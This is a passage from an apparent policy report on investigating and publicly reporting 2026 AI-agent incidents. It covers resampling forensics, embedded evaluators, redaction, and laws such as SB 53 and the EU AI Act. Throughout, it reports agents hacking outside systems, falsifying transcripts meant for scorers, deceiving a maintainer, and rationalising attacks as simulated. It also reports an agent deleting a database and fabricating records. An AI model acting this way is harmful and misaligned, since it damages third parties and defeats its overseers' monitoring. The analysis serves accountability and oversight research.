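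The reviewers' own work needs a record too. Wijk and colleagues report that at least 20% of agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but earlier searches with looser criteria found around 50%. Both figures could be right under different definitions of interest. To compare them, a reader would need the searching model's version and the exact instructions it received.

### Was the investigation independent?

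Critics objected to most of the terms. They thought three people were too few for an incident this large, and that the chosen period left out some of the most alarming events, including the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own machines. They also opposed using a model implicated in the incident for the analysis and letting OpenAI remove text. One critic argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, since OpenAI could refuse to invite the reviewers next time. Another thought the reviewers should have withdrawn once they learned that agents were already coordinating on the first day of the agreed period, because they had only one transcript from before 7 July.

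Wijk and colleagues address the main objection in their report. They knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and they write that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims. They took no payment apart from free model use and did not see OpenAI's own report before publication. Redwood Research calls the access to staff and transcripts an "excellent precedent".

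The critics are right about the terms of the agreement. The investigators were admirably candid about their incentives, but this also confirms that their need for OpenAI's future cooperation influenced the text. Their account of what the agents did is still fairly trustworthy, because they checked OpenAI's data against the message board, found that most of the attack was missing from the data, and obtained the rest. The report is of little help in judging whether the problem was confined to those weeks or whether OpenAI has fixed it, because the agreement excluded both questions.

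Withdrawing would probably have been a mistake, because the public would have had only OpenAI's account and the investigators would have lost the chance to ask for more data. But publishing under these terms is defensible only because the report states them prominently.

### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

An agent may do something harmful for reasons that have little to do with its values. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 post, calls the investigation that should follow a bad action "model forensics". It reports that researchers who looked into concerning behaviour have mostly found benign explanations, so a reviewer who treated every bad action as proof of misalignment would often be wrong.

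In September, Anthropic withdrew the benign explanation it had given in July, when it blamed operational failures and the models' belief that the internet was simulated. It had found biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even if this could cause harm. Anthropic now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

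In one test, separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown each command output from the incident on its own and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. They classified 79% of the outputs as real. During the incident, the model had clearly described the evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. It could therefore recognise the signs of a real system, but seems to have interpreted them differently during the task.

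The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 decided to upload the malicious package, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. By action 250, the share had fallen to about 15%, although the model had kept finding evidence that the internet was real. It was also about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm (27% versus 13%) when told its answer was a private note.

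These tests cast doubt on what the model said, but they don't establish whether its stated belief caused the attack. Resampling can test this by changing the evidence and measuring what the model does:

1. Choose a point just before an important decision. For Mythos 5, one such point was action 67, when it was about to commit to uploading the package.
2. Make several versions of the transcript up to that point. One stays unchanged, one contains added signs of a real system, such as a genuine-looking security certificate, and one contains signs of a fake system.
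3. Let the model continue from each version many times. Another model writes the replies to its commands, so nothing reaches a real system.
4. Have a grader, also a model, decide whether each continuation includes the harmful action.
5. Compare how often this happens in each version.

If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the internet was simulated, signs of a real system should have made it attack less often. At action 67, these signs raised the share of continuations in which it noted that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but they hardly changed its behaviour.

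| Model | Change to the transcript | How often it continued against the target |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs of a real system | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the host is live on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target is a years-old business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner stating that access is not permitted | 23%, almost all of it only reading |
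| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

A model that keeps attacking until it is certain that its target is real is reckless, even if its doubts are sincere, because it will sometimes attack real people. This is true even if the July explanation for Mythos 5 is right. Someone could still defend that explanation, because saying that a target might be real is different from believing that it is, and the model did stop once a line in the output settled the matter.

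A reminder to stay within scope soon lost much of its effect. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of continuations when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came after the reminder. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent actions made it more likely to keep going. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely.

Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as a real company, so more evidence of this made no difference. It assumed that the company had agreed to the exercise. When the researchers asked whether it had authorisation, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had authorised it and whether the authorisation covered a real company's live system, it always conceded that it had none.

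When the researchers restarted the internal research model from the point where it had recognised a real company and stopped, it stopped again within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, the chance that it would have stopped after *n* such stretches would be

1 − (1 − 0.055)^*n*

This passes 50% after 13 stretches, or about 130 actions. But the decisions may not be independent. A model that has just generated a reason to continue may continue again for the same reason, in which case it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which of these cases is closer to the truth.

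In another version of the evaluation, the researchers told the same model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then always gave up within four turns of discovering that its original target had shut down. This suggests that a working way to end the task could have prevented the incident, which is a good reason to test that option before every run.

### What resampling can get wrong

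A resampled model continues from everything in the transcript before the chosen point. If that includes reckless behaviour, the model may continue in the same style, so the rates can overstate how often it would behave this way from a fresh start. The edits can also look artificial. To check for this, the researchers inserted sentences into the research model's reasoning at the point where it had recognised the real company. A neutral sentence raised the share of continuations that stopped from 5.5% to 14%, and a sentence stating that the environment was real raised it to 100%. Interrupting the model therefore caused part of the effect, but the content of the sentence caused most of it.

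The grader may also be too strict or too lenient. Anthropic trusts comparisons between versions more than individual rates, because such an error should affect all versions similarly. The finding that Mythos 5's behaviour did not change is therefore more reliable than the 45% figure.

Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity with interpretability tools, including one that translates it into ordinary sentences. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, the tool's output included a sign that the environment was real. This could mean the model had doubts it did not write down. But the tool's output is sometimes made up, and Anthropic treats the result as only weak evidence.

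No single method was decisive, but several pointed toward the same conclusion. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can build on its analysis. They can check Anthropic's interpretation of the model's reasoning, but they could repeat the resampling only if they were able to restart the same model from the middle of the transcript.

### Replaying the incident in a simulation

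Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents to find out how models behave from a fresh start. One was the hacking task with no solution inside the stated scope. Another model, the auditor, played the environment and the people in it, and tried to draw out bad behaviour. The researchers counted a run as severely harmful if the model did something such as faking an identity, deceiving a person, planting malicious code or breaking into an outsider's system.

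Over 150 runs, the exact rates were 82% for Mythos 5, 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The gap between Mythos 5 and the two newer models is much too large to be chance. The two newer models differ by only about three runs in 150, so these figures don't justify preferring one over the other.

The rates could overstate how often the model would behave this way in real use. The auditor adapts its approach to provoke the model, and nobody knows how often real users set impossible tasks with unclear limits. The model may also be able to tell that it is in a simulation, for example because messages from supposed humans read as if a model wrote them. In every harmful run, the model expressed the belief that something around it was fake. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but decided that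 the people were bots or actors. If a model attacks a simulated maintainer after correctly concluding that no real person is there, this does not show that it would attack a real one.

But this is less reassuring than it sounds, because Mythos 5 also called the real internet a simulation. A model that behaves badly only when it thinks it is being tested is safe only if it can tell when it isn't being tested. The rates could also be too low for a model that recognises a test and behaves better because of it. The simulation is therefore evidence that the newer models are less likely to act this way under similar pressure, but it can't establish how often any of them would harm a real person.

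Results from one scenario may not carry over to another. When the researchers had other models continue the original transcripts, Opus 5 always declined to take Mythos 5's next step but almost never declined to take the research model's. In a separate test of whether models would try to leave their sandbox, Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 was the most likely to do so, but its chart shows 59% for Mythos 5 and 70% for the older Sonnet 4.6. A reviewer with the individual runs could work out whether the text or the chart is correct.

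Anthropic also searched for causes in training, much as METR recommends. It used models to review training episodes, and they flagged mild forms of biased reasoning in about 2% of those from the later stages of Mythos 5's training. Only 0.5% of the flagged episodes, or roughly one in 10,000 overall, involved the excuse that the situation was not real. The flagged share did not rise as training went on. This counts against the idea that training directly rewarded the behaviour, although a habit learned in one kind of task can spread to others.

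Another experiment suggests a possible cause of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic tested eight production models in a simplified simulation of it, and none attacked the imitation Hugging Face. A version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat on its tasks did so in 38% of runs. Learning to cheat in training might therefore make such attacks more likely. The experiment can't show that this happened at OpenAI, whose model was trained differently. Reviewers would need the OpenAI model and its training data to test that.

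### Reviewers who are already inside

In September, Anthropic announced that METR would independently investigate all four of its incidents. The agreement is much broader than OpenAI's. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, or longer if both sides agree. If the eight weeks began with the announcement, they ended in early November. METR's list of updates on 23 November included no report on the investigation, but one could still exist, since the list also omits the August report on OpenAI.

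Both developers have since arranged for outsiders to work inside the company before anything goes wrong. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff had received access similar to employees'. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with four organisations, each working within an agreed scope: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which tests models for deceptive behaviour) and Goodfire (which studies models' internal workings).

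A reviewer already working inside the company can learn how the logs work before an incident and ask staff to preserve evidence on the first day. The reviewer can also look for weaknesses in the monitoring in advance, while an investigator who arrives after an incident can only report that it failed. METR's updates describe a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar METR exercise at Anthropic in March also found some.

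Standing access leaves the problem of incentives in place and may make it worse. People who work beside a company's staff for months may come to see its decisions as reasonable, and they have more to lose if the company ends the arrangement. METR has a role at both developers, so a weakness in its methods could affect the reviews of both. The other three organisations at OpenAI are a partial safeguard if their scopes overlap enough for one to notice what another missed.

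Reviewers with this much access are also targets for theft. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its public systems, although it believes they obtained no sensitive information. Examining transcripts and running models on the developer's machines is therefore safer than taking copies away.

For high-risk evaluations, the agreement should specify what happens after an incident. Once someone confirms an outside effect, the reviewers should automatically receive the list of runs, all transcripts and a way to run the model in isolation. They should also be able to extend the period under investigation if the evidence leads beyond it. At OpenAI, the investigators had to negotiate for their data while the company was still dealing with the attack. The agreed period also ended six days before agents took over the cluster.

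## Reporting the record: who sees what, and when

Reviewers who work under a confidentiality agreement can read a whole transcript, including working attack code and victims' names. Most other people should not see all of this, but they still need a trustworthy account of what happened. Evaluators can provide one by reporting in levels, giving each audience the parts of the record it needs and telling it what they withheld and why.

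### Four audiences

An affected party needs enough detail to search and repair its own systems. A regulator has to judge whether the public is still at risk and whether the developer followed the law. Independent reviewers test the developer's account, so they need the full record, under confidentiality. The public needs enough to judge whether the conclusions follow from the evidence. The table shows a reasonable way to divide the record among everyone except the reviewers.

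| Part of the record | Affected party | Regulator | Public | Why the public gets less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Whatever explains why the agent chose this target | Full prompts, scope and sign-off | Prompts without the test answers | Future models could learn the answers |
| Model, harness and settings | Which model it was and which safeguards were off | Full configuration | The same as the affected party, plus rough budgets | Trade secrets |
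| Access and resources | Addresses, accounts and credentials the agent used against it | Full inventory and isolation tests | What the agent was allowed to reach and what it could reach | Some routes may still be open |
| Event log | Every entry about its own systems | Timeline, and the full log on request | Timeline and selected transcripts | Exploits and personal data |
| Monitoring and stopping | When staff noticed, and whether the agent has stopped | Every alert and decision | Dates of the main alerts and decisions | Details could help others evade the monitors |
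| Outside effects | Everything about its own systems | All effects, with names | All effects, with names only by consent | Victims' privacy |

OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack does not include the prompt the researchers gave their agents, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI could probably have published it. ExploitGym comes with standard prompt templates, which a company can use unchanged or adapt, and OpenAI did not answer a question about this. The agents' beliefs about scoring drove much of the attack, so the prompt is among the most useful things for other evaluators to see. OpenAI may have had a good reason to leave it out, but the report does not mark a redaction, so readers can't tell.

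### Reasons for withholding, and a remedy for each

The clearest reason to withhold part of a record is that it contains reusable exploits. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in the package server, which many other companies also run. Publishing working attack code would have put those companies at risk until the maker had fixed the flaws. This risk justifies only a delay in publication. Evaluators can tell the maker first, publish the general type of flaw, and set a date for releasing the rest. Hugging Face published a detailed post-mortem on 29 July, 16 days after the attack ended. Forlini reports that it contains specific lines of code and evidence from the company's systems.

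Trade secret claims are harder for an outsider to assess. OpenAI cited intellectual property as its reason for withholding the agents' budgets and for limiting how much raw reasoning the outside investigators could quote. Competitors could presumably train their own models on a large collection of such reasoning. When the secret is a number, the developer can publish a less precise version. OpenAI did disclose that some budgets were "far beyond those available for OpenAI's external products", but "far beyond" could mean five times or five hundred times. Other evaluators would learn much more from a rounded ratio, while competitors would learn only a little.

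Anthropic released a Mythos 5 transcript, including the model's reasoning, with only light redactions. That one transcript reveals far less than the 1,300 that OpenAI's investigators read, and Anthropic chose which of its seven runs to release. Even so, the release makes it hard to argue that raw reasoning is always too valuable to publish.

Victims often want to stay anonymous, and most of the 2026 reports respected this. A consistent label such as OpenAI's "Organization 1" lets readers follow a victim through a report without learning its name. But a label may not protect a victim if the report quotes a message that an agent posted on a public website, because anyone can search for the quotation and find the person who replied. Evaluators should paraphrase such messages and let each victim check the draft. Victims must also remain free to publish their own accounts. Hugging Face disclosed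 the attack five days before OpenAI accepted responsibility, and Hugging Face's later post-mortem was more technical than OpenAI's.

A published transcript can leak test answers, and a model later trained on it may pass the test from memory. Agents tested on ExploitGym worked out that the benchmark calculated each flag from a secret starting value. Wijk and colleagues report that one agent confirmed this by extracting a real flag, which matched the default value. Evaluators can easily make every published flag useless by changing that value before the next test, but they cannot invalidate a worked-out attack on a real vulnerability this way. Transcripts that contain such an attack should stay private until the evaluators retire the task, and should then carry a unique marker string that developers can use to filter them out of training data.

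Fear of liability is different because it can discourage a company from reporting at all. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and that 15 states had earlier told the company to preserve its documents. A cautious lawyer at another company might conclude that it is safest to publish as little as possible.

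The law can make honest reporting less risky without excusing the harm. California's *SB 53* (2025), a law on the most powerful AI models, forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. It also exempts incident reports from public-records requests. Lawmakers could go further and prevent courts from treating a first notice of an incident as an admission of fault if it was filed promptly. The underlying logs should remain available as evidence, since victims may need them to claim damages.

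Even the legislators who receive California's incident reports may get versions from which companies have removed what they call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). The state's whistleblower protections also leave out some of the people most likely to notice a problem. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law does not protect outside evaluation providers from retaliation if they make a report or help a government investigation. A small testing company that reports a large customer could lose much of its income.

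Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wants the law to require companies to publish agent traces, which show what engineers asked for and what the agents did. As a victim, he has good reason not to rely on voluntary disclosure. But publishing every trace would expose other victims' data, live exploits and test answers. A better rule would require developers to preserve all traces and give them to independent reviewers, who would choose a representative set to publish so that developers couldn't release only the traces that make them look best.

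### How to show that something is missing

OpenAI and the outside investigators agreed at the start that the published report could describe the investigation's scope and terms. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. When it did, the two sides tried to agree on wording that told readers what was missing. A redaction statement at the top of the report covers anything they could not describe. It states that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

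This is a good safeguard because the statement comes from people who saw the original. If OpenAI had insisted on removing an important fact without telling readers, the investigators would have had to drop or change the statement, and readers would have noticed. But the statement covers only removals. Wijk and colleagues also made corrections and changed the drafts' structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. Such edits can weaken a report even if every fact survives. A list of the substantive changes made at the developer's request would address this.

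The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version. The published report paraphrases others and puts the paraphrases in curly braces, so readers can tell which words are the agent's own. Angle brackets mark words whose meaning the investigators were unsure of. The difference between quotation and paraphrase matters most for questions about motive. One agent's raw reasoning on finding other agents begins "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Another passage appears only as a paraphrase, "The fetched paths of other users are in the cache", followed by a remark that this is important. Readers can't tell whether that agent was excited, worried or merely taking notes. If evaluators can quote only some passages directly, they should choose those where the exact wording affects the conclusion.

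METR has also checked redactions that a developer made to its own reports. In 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work or systems. METR received drafts with and without the redactions, and obtained further private evidence in writing and in conversation. It found that the public version marked the redactions accurately and that the reasons Anthropic had given in public justified them "on balance". Because "on balance" could cover individual redactions that METR would not have made, a verdict on each one would be more informative.

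In 2026, METR reviewed the unredacted version of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It received one version dated 11 February and another dated 3 March, published a separate review of each, and added an appendix on how the two reviews differed. It promised a new review if Anthropic's public version changed in a way that affected METR's opinion. Access to private material does not seem to have stopped METR from criticising the report. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but criticised the reasoning in several places.

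These examples suggest that a well-marked redaction should show where it is, what kind of material is missing, why it was removed, who outside the company has seen the original, and when the reason for removing it expires. SB 53 already requires some of this for the safety frameworks and reports on new models that developers must publish. A developer that redacts one of these documents has to describe the character of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as that is safe, and keep the original for five years. The rule does not cover voluntary incident reports.

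Developers can also commit themselves to the hidden text. Let *t* be the original passage and *r* a long random number. The developer publishes

*c* = H(*r*, *t*)

next to the paraphrase, where H is a hash function of the kind used in a hash chain. Years later, a reviewer who receives *r* and *t* can recalculate *c* and confirm that nobody has altered the passage. The random number is essential. If the hidden text is a budget of between 1 and 1,000 hours, anyone could hash all 1,000 possibilities and find the one that matches. A random number of 128 bits raises the number of combinations to more than 10^38 for each possible budget. The method cannot show that a paraphrase is fair, but it gives a later reviewer a reliable original to compare it with.

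### First notice, preliminary account, full report, corrections

Evaluators who report in stages can warn people within days and still take months to prepare the explanation. The developers reported this way in 2026, but without a common plan.

| Stage | When | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First notice | Within a day or two of confirming an outside effect | What to check, and whether the agent has stopped | OpenAI accepted responsibility publicly on 21 July, a day after it connected its agents with the attack |
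| Preliminary account | Within about two weeks | Timeline, known models and runs, open questions | Anthropic's post of 30 July, six days after it had identified three incidents |
| Full report | Within a few months | Tested explanations, the search for other cases, fixes | OpenAI's report of 26 August and Anthropic's assessment of 9 September |
| Dated corrections | Whenever something changes | The old statement, the new one and the reason | METR's reviews of the February and March versions |

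Publishing the preliminary account is the riskiest stage of reporting. Most of the facts in Anthropic's July post have held up, but its explanation that operational failures were mainly to blame has not. A mistaken explanation can do damage because people use it to decide what to fix. Closing the network would be enough if it were the whole problem, but if the model also reasons in a biased way, it may behave badly when another barrier fails.

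A preliminary account should therefore separate what the evaluators observed from how they explain it, and should name the test that could prove the explanation wrong. Anthropic could have written something like this in July:

> In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as simulated. We do not yet know whether this belief caused the attack. We will test this by re-running the model with stronger evidence that the systems are real, and publish the result by 15 September.

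The date is as important as the hedging. Without one, a company could call everything provisional and never return to the subject.

When a report is corrected, the earlier version should stay online because people will already have quoted it. Longer reports may also omit material from earlier ones. OpenAI's staff showed examples of the agents' messages at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, but Forlini found none of them in the written report three weeks later. A full report should link to every earlier statement and identify the ones it replaces. Anthropic says it is setting up a regular process, separate from system cards, for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with criteria for what it reports and when. Such criteria would make it easier to tell whether a long silence means nothing has happened.

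### What laws and pledges require

The legal duties that exist or take effect by early 2027 are much narrower than this.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Required contents | Unreleased model in an internal test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | Relevant information and possible corrective measures | Disputed |
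| EU code of practice | The same | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; then updates and a final report | Dates, harm, victims, model, chain of events, root cause, response | Disputed |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Date, why it qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same as in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same as in California | Yes, from 1 January 2027 |
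| White House accord | None for incidents | None for incidents | None for incidents | The promised controls cover training as well as deployment |
| Paris Call | Serious incident | None | A shared alert | Unclear |

Both state laws define a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, so they cover unreleased models above that threshold. Their reporting forms include a question about whether an incident involved internal use. Models trained with less computing power fall outside both laws, however capable they are.

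The definition of an incident is the bigger obstacle. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident is one of the following:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" refers to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
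- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The last category requires no injury, but it excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit. None of the 2026 cases clearly qualifies. AISI's agent deceived a software maintainer, not the model's developer. OpenAI's agents come closer, since hundreds of them worked on ways to falsify the transcripts they expected a scorer to read. ExploitGym measures hacking, not deception of the developer, so the exception for evaluations may not apply. But OpenAI could argue that the behaviour did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders cannot easily find out whether OpenAI filed one.

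New York's reporting deadline is stricter. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, the 72 hours start when a developer either determines that an incident has happened or knows enough to reasonably believe it. An alert that staff confirmed and then dismissed could therefore start the period. California's period starts when the developer discovers the incident, which gives a company with poor monitoring more time. The governor of New York signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley.

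Reporting deadlines would have made little difference to OpenAI's public disclosure, which came on 21 July. If the Hugging Face attack had qualified for reporting, OpenAI would have had until 23 July under New York's rule and 4 August under California's, counting from the day it identified the agents as its own. A duty to report would have made more difference in May or June, when staff already knew that agents were reaching the internet. But nobody had been hurt at that point, and the definition of a reportable incident would not have applied.

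Neither state law requires anything like a run record, and a developer could meet the contents rule with a few sentences. Both laws place the reporting duty on developers, so a vendor such as Irregular or a government tester does not have to report what happens in its own environment. Providing a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so a developer need not publish a report on the model before such a test. New York's new AI office, part of the Department of Financial Services, may consider additional reporting requirements, including information after an incident, and could use this power to require an index of the record without a new law.

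The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary, though President Trump called it morally binding. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The controls are meant to keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, so the accord addresses the 2026 incidents more directly than either state law. But it does not require anyone to tell victims, regulators or the public about an incident.

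The six signatories have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work. The minimum internal standards would be a sensible place to require run records, because an auditor cannot check a test's controls without evidence from the test.

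The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines. The Call's main advantage over the accord is that a warning could reach other developers, several of which may be using the same faulty test environment.

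### Does the EU's research exemption cover these tests?

The EU rules require the most information. Article 55 of the AI Act applies to the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". The Act defines a serious incident as one that involves a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

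The code of practice, which companies can follow voluntarily to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. They must then send an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. If the code had applied to the attack on Hugging Face, a first report would have been due by 25 July.

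Whether it applied is disputed. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) points out that the duties apply once a company places a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with the research model behind most of the attack. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Next Web reports that some lawyers think this puts the tests outside the law. The European Commission seems less sure. According to Reuters (December 2026), Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

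There are at least three arguments that the exemption does not apply. One is that Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents were acting on the real internet. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. An accidental escape from a sandbox does not fit that definition well, and although AISI's deliberate use of the open internet fits somewhat better, AISI is not the provider of the models.

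A second argument concerns what counts as one model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as part of one model's lifecycle. If OpenAI's research model came from the same run as a product on sale in Europe, the Commission could argue that the duties already applied to it. The configuration record should give the model's main training stages, which would settle the factual question of whether the two came from the same run.

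About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. If Sol was already on the European market in July, the exclusion for work before release would not cover those runs. The Commission would still have to show that the incident was serious as the Act defines it, and the theft of private data and code may or may not be enough.

On a plain reading, the exemption probably protects the research model unless the model shares its pre-training with a product. That is bad for public safety because evaluators switch off safeguards mainly in tests before release, so the exemption covers the period when a serious incident is especially likely. Lawmakers could keep the exemption for ordinary research and end it as soon as a test affects an outsider. For now, the exemption removes only duties under the AI Act, and European laws on data protection and computer crime still apply.

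### What the existing templates leave out

Report writers can start from several templates. *STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for describing evaluations in developers' published model reports, and its first version covers chemical and biological risks. A report that follows it should state what danger a test measures, how the testers built and graded it, which model they used, how they tried to bring out the model's full ability, how well people do on the same test, and what the results mean for the overall risk. The OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents in the same year. It has 29 criteria, according to AI Investigations, a website for incident investigators.

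| Part of the record | STREAM | OECD framework | EU code | California's form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Example tasks | Little | Inputs that contributed | No |
| Model, harness and settings | Yes, in some detail | Basic facts about the system | Which model | Only whether the use was internal |
| Access and resources | Tools given to the model | No | No | No |
| Event log | No | Supporting material | Chain of events | Short description |
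| Monitoring and stopping | No | No | Safeguards that failed or that the model got around | No |
| Outside effects | No | Yes | Yes | Short description |

STREAM's gaps are understandable, because a model that answers questions about biology can't break into a stranger's server. Of the four, STREAM is the best for judging a score. The OECD framework and the EU code cover harm better, and the code also calls for a root cause. But none of the four calls for a record of what the agent could reach, which a reviewer would use to find a hole that no agent has exploited yet. Nor do they call for the number of runs the evaluators searched before concluding there were no other cases.

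A more basic problem is that a form records answers but not the evidence for them. The site AI Investigations criticizes the OECD framework for not explaining how to establish the facts it asks for. The site describes a 2025 case in which a Replit coding agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, falsely claimed that the deletion could not be undone, and fabricated records. A company that filled in its incident form from the agent's explanation would have reported a permanent loss. The site makes a similar point about Article 73 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems but not general-purpose models. The article requires an investigation and forbids altering the evidence, but specifies no method. There is also no common standard for preserving an agent's session, its context at the moment of failure, or the commands it ran.

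Regulators could ask developers to send a one-page index with the first notice. It would list each part of the record and state whether it exists, who holds it, who outside the company has checked it, and how long the holder will keep it. The index would reveal no exploits, victims or trade secrets. If a developer has no network logs, or has already locked away the model, the regulator would learn this within days, while it may still be possible to preserve the rest of the record.
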